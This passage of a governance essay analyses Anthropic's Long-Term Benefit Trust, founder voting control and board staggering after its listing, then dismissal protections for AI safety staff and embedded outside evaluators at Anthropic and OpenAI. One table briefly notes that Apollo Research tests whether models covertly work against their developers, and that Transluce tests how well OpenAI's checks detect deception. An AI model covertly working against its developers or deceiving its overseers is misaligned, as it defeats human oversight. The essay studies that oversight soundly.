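Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that together with the employees "they can overrule" the Trust. This could happen in a disputed removal if the nominating committee refused to let the Trust remove a designated director sympathetic to the founders, and the employees sided with the committee. If at least four of the seven founders also agreed on how to vote their special share, which elects three directors, those three and the designated director would have four of the seven board votes, enough to defeat the Trust's other three directors.

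But this works only if the designated director already agrees with the founders. The committee can refuse the Trust's nominations and removals, but according to 凤凰网, founders and employees cannot start either process themselves. They therefore cannot use an employee vote to remove a designated director who is loyal to the Trust. They can block a new nominee, which leaves the seat empty and the board tied, but under the reported rule they cannot elect their own candidate.

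| Decision | Can the founders and employees defeat the Trust? |
|---|---|
| Removing a designated director who sides with management | Yes, if the committee refuses and the employees support it |
| Filling the designated seat | They can block a nominee, but not elect one themselves |
| Keeping a designated director who sides with the Trust | No, unless the stockholders can remove the director for cause |
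| Choosing or removing the other three Class T directors | No, with the same exception |
| Choosing trustees | No |

Mowshowitz's conclusion is therefore right about one important case but too broad as a general rule. The employees' other powers may also support it, since Popular AI says Class E stock carries a vote on "specified protections", some of which could concern the Trust. This gives trustees reason to take great care over the designated seat. In October 2026 one of the Trust's four seats was vacant. If that is the designated seat, the choice of a successor to Jay Kreps could be the first test of the committee's willingness to refuse.

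### What became of the stockholders' override

Before the listing, stockholders could override the Trust by a vote of 85 percent of all voting stock or by separate votes of three groups. ifeng.com (凤凰网) reports that the Trust will now continue until 85 percent of ordinary stockholders vote to end it, or until the trustees end it with the board's approval.

The separate route through three groups does not appear in that account. Two of the groups consisted of preferred stock, which companies normally convert into common stock when they list, so the route would have lost most of its voters. If the route no longer exists, the Trust is considerably safer, because that route could require far less than 85 percent of the vote.

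How hard it would be to win the 85 percent vote depends on which votes count. 凤凰网 mentions the vote when describing the period after founder control ends, when Class A holders would cast all the general votes. If stockholders could use it earlier, the difficulty would depend on whether the founders' special share counted.

| When stockholders vote | Votes that count | What ending the Trust would take |
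|---|---|---|
| While Class F exists, if it counts | All general votes | The founders' 50.1% and about 70% of Class A votes |
| While Class F exists, if it does not count | Class A only | 85% of Class A votes, including the founders' own |
| After Class F ends | Class A only | 85% of Class A votes |

In the first row, the founders hold 50.1 of the 85 points required, so Class A holders must supply the other 34.9 out of their 49.9, or 70 percent. The founders could also block the vote alone. In the other two rows, any holders with just over 15 percent of Class A votes could block it. The seven founders own roughly a tenth of the Class A stock, or more if business partners hold a great deal of Class N, so they would need few allies to do so.

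Outside investors would therefore find it very hard to end the Trust against the founders' wishes. The founders cannot end it alone either, but in the first row they would already hold more than half the votes they needed. As before the listing, the danger is that founders and investors join forces after the Trust has angered both.

The trustees can close the Trust only with the board's approval. This prevents demoralised trustees from closing it if enough directors want it to continue. It gives less protection against trustees whom the company has won over, since they would have chosen most of the directors whose approval they need.

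Anthropic has also planned for its Class T stock passing to someone outside the Trust. Directors would still have to follow the company's "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose", according to KSL. That purpose leaves directors wide discretion, so the new owner could elect people with very different ideas about what benefits humanity.

### A staggered board after the founders

Once the founders' special share is gone, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three years. With seven seats, the groups would have two, two and three members. Stockholders would vote on one group each year.

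While the Trust exists, staggering directors' terms will make little difference to who has a majority. It would slow investors in winning the three seats that the Trust does not fill, but even if they won all three, the Trust's four directors could outvote them.

The new rule would matter far more if both the founders' share and the Trust were gone. A hostile investor would need four seats for a majority. If the whole board were elected every year, one meeting would be enough, but under the new rule no annual election would offer more than three seats. Any two consecutive elections would offer at least four, so the investor could take control in a little over a year if the first election was soon, or in up to two years if it was not. Stockholders would also normally need cause to remove these directors early.

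KSL notes that most large American companies have abandoned staggered boards this century because annual elections make directors more responsive to stockholders. Anthropic has a particular reason to want the delay, since it has long worried that authoritarian governments or other dangerous owners could gain control of AI. A delay of a year or two would give directors and regulators time to react to a takeover.

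But the same rule could constrain the Trust, because a staggered board's protection against removal without cause also covers directors elected through special stock. Unless Anthropic's certificate preserves the Trust's freedom to dismiss the directors it elects, the trustees might have to wait up to three years to replace one who had stopped paying attention to safety. The trustees themselves would still serve one-year terms.

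### Protection from investors or entrenchment of founders?

Anthropic planned the special share to help insulate its leaders from outside stockholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. In its filing, the company called the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that the company asked its stockholders to approve the change.

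The advantage of insulation is that a director who supports an expensive delay to a new model does not have to worry about the next annual meeting, and neither does the chief executive. Such a delay could cause the share price to fall sharply, and activist investors could respond by campaigning for new directors. Under Anthropic's rules, they have almost no chance of winning unless the founders deadlock. If public stockholders instead had a majority of the general votes, they could elect three directors and might then need only one more to defeat the Trust.

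Anthropic is also not unusual in having more than one class of stock. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class. Since 1980, such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while technology companies with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

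These figures should reassure investors only a little. Founders of the most promising companies can demand extra votes because investors badly want to buy the shares, so the companies might have done as well without the extra votes. Three years is also too short to measure the harm from entrenchment, most of which occurs when founders stay on after their judgement has declined. A high share price also isn't evidence that a company is developing AI safely.

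The more serious objection is that the rules insulate Anthropic's founders, who are also executives, and executives can put pressure on a safety overseer just as investors can. Dario Amodei is chief executive and Daniela Amodei is president, and both sit on the board that is supposed to check them. If they made a serious mistake about safety, public stockholders could not vote them out. Only the Trust could elect enough directors to replace the chief executive, and it might need the employees' support to do so.

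Once the founders have given away most of their shares, they will have less to gain personally from a rushed release, which helps if the worry is greed. But they will also lose less than other stockholders if they manage the company badly, and no owner with a larger stake can overrule them. Much therefore depends on their judgement, just as Frazier thought the Trust depended on the character of its members.

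The listing gives public stockholders one power, easier access to the courts. At a company of Anthropic's size, listing lowers the minimum holding for a lawsuit over the balance between profit and public purpose from 2 percent of the shares to $2 million worth. At the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2 percent would cost $30 billion. At the offer price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, so a modest group of investors could now bring such a case. They could argue that the company had neglected either safety or profit. But directors who had considered both and had no conflict of interest would probably win, so a lawsuit is a poor substitute for a vote.

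The insulation also covers only voting, and some of Anthropic's largest investors are suppliers with other ways to apply pressure. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of stock during the listing and that Anthropic can ask it for another $10 billion in financing, subject to conditions. According to Rijo, Google can tie funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the published contract. The chip company Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for equipment rent. If delaying a model meant missing a revenue target, Anthropic could lose money it had counted on without any investor casting a vote. The $117 billion from the listing reduces this risk for now, but the risk may grow again because Anthropic spends so much on computing power.

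On balance, the founders' special share is a sensible defence against investors who would punish caution, but its open-ended duration is hard to justify on those grounds. Anthropic let the founders decide whether to give up control, though it could have required them to seek renewed approval from Class A holders after ten years.

### Does an employee vote contain the pressure staff can exert?

After OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and the directors had no way to tell how many meant it. 凤凰网 says Anthropic's rules seem to build this kind of employee power into the company's structure. Doing so could make staff pressure easier to manage or encourage more of it.

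A formal vote has several advantages over an open letter. Employees can object to one director without demanding that the whole board resign or threatening to leave. If the ballot is secret, they can also disagree with their managers safely, whereas OpenAI's staff had to decide whether to sign a letter that their colleagues and executives would read. Trustees would learn from the result how much support they really had.

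The vote could even strengthen the Trust. Employees who worry about safety might support trustees who wanted to remove a complacent director, and executives would struggle to dismiss the result as outside interference. Google's staff showed in 2019 that employees do not always want the same overseers as management.

But the nominating committee decides whether a vote takes place, and 凤凰网 describes no matching right for the trustees to bypass the committee and appeal to employees. Executives usually know staff opinion better than outside trustees do. The committee can approve the Trust's decision when it expects to lose a vote, avoiding a public defeat, and refuse when it expects to win. Most votes held would then be ones that management expected to win.

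Executives would also have an advantage in the campaign, because they speak to employees every day and influence their pay and promotion. Trustees are part-time outsiders with no workforce of their own, and they may be unable to explain their reasons fully if the dispute involves confidential information. Employees who own ordinary stock also have money at stake, and since the listing they can watch its price fall while they decide. Rules could reduce the imbalance by guaranteeing a secret ballot, giving the trustees equal access to staff and keeping managers from campaigning on company time.

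The vote also does not prevent employees on the losing side from leaving. If most employees back the trustees but the best researchers do not, a competitor may offer to hire those researchers together. They would forfeit their Class E stock by joining a rival, but that stock has no economic value, so losing it would hardly stop anyone. The same could happen if the Trust removes one of its other three directors. Employees have no formal vote on those removals and may feel that threatening to resign is the only way to be heard.

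The largest effect on trustees may come before any ballot. If they expect the committee to refuse and the staff to support the refusal, they may leave a weak director in place to avoid a fight that would damage their standing. Outsiders would then see a designated director with a long, apparently secure tenure and no sign that the Trust had wanted anyone else.

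## Dismissal protection for safety staff and embedded evaluators

Directors and trustees learn most of what they know about a company's models from its staff. In the United States, those staff usually work "at will", so the company can dismiss them at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. The people who assess a model's risks from day to day may therefore have less job security than the overseers who rely on their work.

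### OpenAI's safety teams and exit agreements

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team until both resigned in May 2024. Within days, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share.

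OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team when its head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, and it closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Closing a team removes its head from the role without a dismissal, and the company only has to say that it is reorganising. A company can have good reasons to spread safety work across departments, though, because it may influence more decisions there.

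OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in April 2024, accusing him of leaking information. He says the document he shared contained nothing sensitive, and that the company also held against him a memo he had sent to directors about weak security. OpenAI denies that the memo led to his departure. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and most disputed dismissals raise the same problem, because the employer can nearly always offer another reason.

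OpenAI could use pay to pressure even people who had already left. On May 17, 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a secret agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign. He estimated that the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

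Congress cannot cut a sitting judge's salary, but OpenAI's staff had no similar protection for pay they had already earned. The threat of losing that pay applied once they had left, when they would otherwise be freest to speak because they no longer had a job to lose. The threat could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out, and the secrecy clause kept outsiders from learning why.

Sam Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, with his signature, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. The documents also let the company exclude people from its tender offers, so a former employee might keep the equity but be unable to sell it.

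Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It released them from the promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual, and dropped the clause from its standard exit papers. In June CNBC reported that current and former staff would be able to sell equity on equal terms. OpenAI made these changes after bad publicity, without an order from a court or regulator.

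### What whistleblower laws protect

That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them much, because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them came from conduct that was not yet illegal.

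California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. Since January 2026 it has protected employees of frontier developers, companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on an ordinary product team has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The second ground is unusual because the employee doesn't have to allege that anyone broke a law.

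Protection also depends on whom the employee tells. SB 53 covers disclosures to California's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not to journalists or the public. A developer may not use a contract to stop the covered disclosures, but SB 53 alone would not void a clause that only took away the right to criticize the developer publicly, which Kokotajlo had refused to give up.

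An employee who sues has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps an employee in a dispute like Aschenbrenner's, where each side gives a different reason for the dismissal. A court can order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues, and to pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and normally give their directors a quarterly summary of the reports.

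In the European Union, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the act. The protection took effect in August 2026 and covers contractors, shareholders, trainees and former staff as well as employees. They can report internally or to an authority, and in some circumstances to the public, such as when an authority has failed to act or the danger is imminent. If an employer harms someone who has made a protected report, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. Nobody can sign these rights away, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could not block a protected report. But the directive protects only reports about breaches of the law, so a report about a danger that breaks no rule may not qualify.

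Both laws ban retaliation, but neither gives anyone security in a post. If a company closes its safety team to save money and dismisses a head who has never made a protected report, the head has no claim under either law. A head who did make such a report can sue, but still loses if the company proves that it would have closed the team anyway. The laws give the least help to a researcher whose careful work slows releases but never amounts to a formal warning.

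### The data protection officer

European law already gives one kind of internal overseer more protection than this. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), public bodies and companies that handle personal data in certain risky ways must appoint a data protection officer, who advises the organisation and monitors whether it obeys the law. The officer may be an employee or an outside contractor. Article 38(3) bars the organisation from instructing the officer on how to do this work and from dismissing or penalising the officer for doing it. It also requires the officer to report directly to top management.

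Like a whistleblower law, Article 38(3) forbids penalties imposed for a particular reason, but it protects the officer in all of the job's ordinary duties, not only in reporting a breach. Under European regulators' guidance, a penalty can be a delayed promotion, a refused benefit or even a threat, but an organisation may still dismiss an officer for reasons such as theft, harassment or other gross misconduct.

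German law goes further by allowing an employer that must appoint a data protection officer to dismiss that person only for just cause, even when the dismissal has nothing to do with data protection. In 2018 the engineering company Leistritz dismissed its officer, who also led its legal team, because it was reorganising and wanted outside contractors to do both jobs. German courts held that this did not count as just cause. The Federal Labour Court then asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a national law could protect an officer so strongly.

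The Court of Justice ruled in June 2022, in *Leistritz AG v LH*, that a national rule could give data protection officers more protection from dismissal than the GDPR does, provided it did not undermine the GDPR's aims. A rule would undermine those aims if it stopped an employer from dismissing an officer who no longer had the necessary professional qualities or who failed to carry out the job as the GDPR requires. Removal for incapacity therefore has to remain possible. Hamilton opposed removing judges for incapacity, but here a court can decide whether the incapacity is real.

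In a third model, EU institutions appoint their own data protection officers for renewable terms of three to five years. An institution can dismiss an officer early only if the officer no longer meets the conditions for the job and the European Data Protection Supervisor, an outside regulator, agrees.

| Rule | Who has protection | What the employer may not do | Can the employer dismiss them in a genuine reorganisation? |
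|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Retaliate for a protected report | Yes |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | People who learn of breaches through their work | Retaliate for a protected report | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 38(3) | Data protection officers | Dismiss or penalise them for doing the job | Yes |
| German law | Officers whom the employer is obliged to appoint | Dismiss them without just cause | Normally no |
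| Rules for EU institutions | The institutions' own officers | Remove them early without the regulator's consent | No |

OpenAI's closure of its Superalignment team was also a reorganisation, so only the models in the last two rows would have helped a safety chief in that position. Neither would have stopped Leike from resigning or given him the computing power he wanted.

Data protection officers are also better protected than Google's advisory council, which the company could close. The law requires the post, so a company cannot get rid of an inconvenient officer by abolishing it. But the officer has no veto, and management can ignore the officer's advice. The model suits a single named officer better than a department of a hundred people, which a company has to be able to reorganise as the research changes.

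### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Embedded evaluators are members of an outside organisation who get employee-like access to a developer to assess it. The developer does not employ them, so it cannot dismiss them, but it can take away their access. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators "ongoing" access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes and criticises this pledge. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun work.

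METR's six evaluators have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use much the same internal tools as the company's own risk teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with colleagues. It has compared the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise.

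However, a bank cannot remove its examiners, whereas Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it at will. An "ongoing" arrangement also has no fixed term. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge gives some protection to the role of evaluator but none to METR, since a company could replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one and still keep the pledge.

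Anthropic has less leverage over METR through money than through access, because METR cannot do embedded evaluations without access and only the developers can grant it. Anthropic says evaluators should not own equity in a developer they assess or depend on it financially. METR's *Updates* list about $71 million in funding commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. AI companies do give METR free use of their models, as METR discloses on its home page.

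Gyges also objects that the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Protection from dismissal would not help with this, since evaluators who cannot be removed may still go easy on their friends.

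Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first large assessment since the announcement, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It had looser limits on redaction, perhaps because METR and Anthropic had agreed on the terms earlier. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still state its main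 conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

Earlier in the year METR had studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together and had less to withhold. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it identifies, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Two assessments are too few to establish a pattern, but there is reason to expect one, because evaluators with deeper access see more trade secrets. The public may therefore have to take more of their findings on trust.

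METR's record shows that an evaluator can criticise Anthropic and keep its access. In May, a review by METR (2026) found that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other errors, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. But in both reviews METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, so nobody yet knows what would happen to its access if it concluded that a model was too dangerous to use.

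### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced four agreements. The table draws on the evaluators' announcements and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it examines | Length | What it will publish |
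|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December | One report, on released models only |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring systems | Two assessments planned | Its findings, subject to redaction |
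| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | A continuing collaboration | Some findings, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research and Transluce have fixed terms, but the terms are very short and OpenAI decides whether to renew them, which is the problem Hamilton described. An evaluator on consecutive six-week terms would need the company's agreement more than eight times a year. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes plans for a broader assessment in early 2027, whose details are not yet settled. OpenAI has the right to see Transluce's report before publication, so it may already know the findings when it agrees to those details.

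Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and temporary workspace. OpenAI approves each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". These would also be useful at Anthropic, where a trustee left the Trust for a senior job at the company.

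All four evaluators can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that the company had already asked in September for time to fix problems before publication. Such delays are normal in computer security, where an early report could help attackers. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction from Apollo Research merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises the organisation's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce can also report which access requests OpenAI refused.

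The restrictions on talking to staff are more troubling. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research, the evaluators must involve the company before any substantive conversation. They also cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

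An employee who takes a serious concern to an embedded evaluator risks exposure. California's SB 53 may not help, because it does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators. It does not protect the evaluators either, since it covers only the developer's employees. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have extended whistleblower protection to contractors and unpaid advisers. Amending SB 53 so that embedded evaluators can both make and receive protected reports would close both gaps.

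OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary agreements but concludes they fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like".

OpenAI's arrangement could make its evaluators harder to ignore, because Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. It may have no staff of its own, so the evaluators could give it information that has not passed through management. They would be better protected if OpenAI needed the committee's consent to end an assessment early or refuse a renewal, much as EU institutions need their regulator's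 consent to dismiss a data protection officer.

### Evaluators from the government

The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the U.S. Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The bill is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

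Such a law would bar a developer from ending an evaluator's placement over findings it disliked, and would require it to admit the next evaluator as well. The evaluator's job security would depend on the government instead. Officials who want good relations with the industry, or fast progress in AI, could reassign a strict evaluator or choose a lenient one.

This has happened in banking, which Anthropic compared its arrangement to. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York placed Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs as an examiner in 2011 and dismissed her after about seven months. She says her superiors had pressed her to change her finding that Goldman had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed says it dismissed her for poor performance. A federal judge threw out her lawsuit in 2014, partly because the guidance she accused Goldman of breaching was not a law or regulation, so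 whistleblower law did not protect her.

Congress could avoid repeating this by giving government evaluators fixed terms longer than one assessment and letting an independent body review any early removal. Rotating them between developers after each term would reduce the risk that they grow too close to the people they assess. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.
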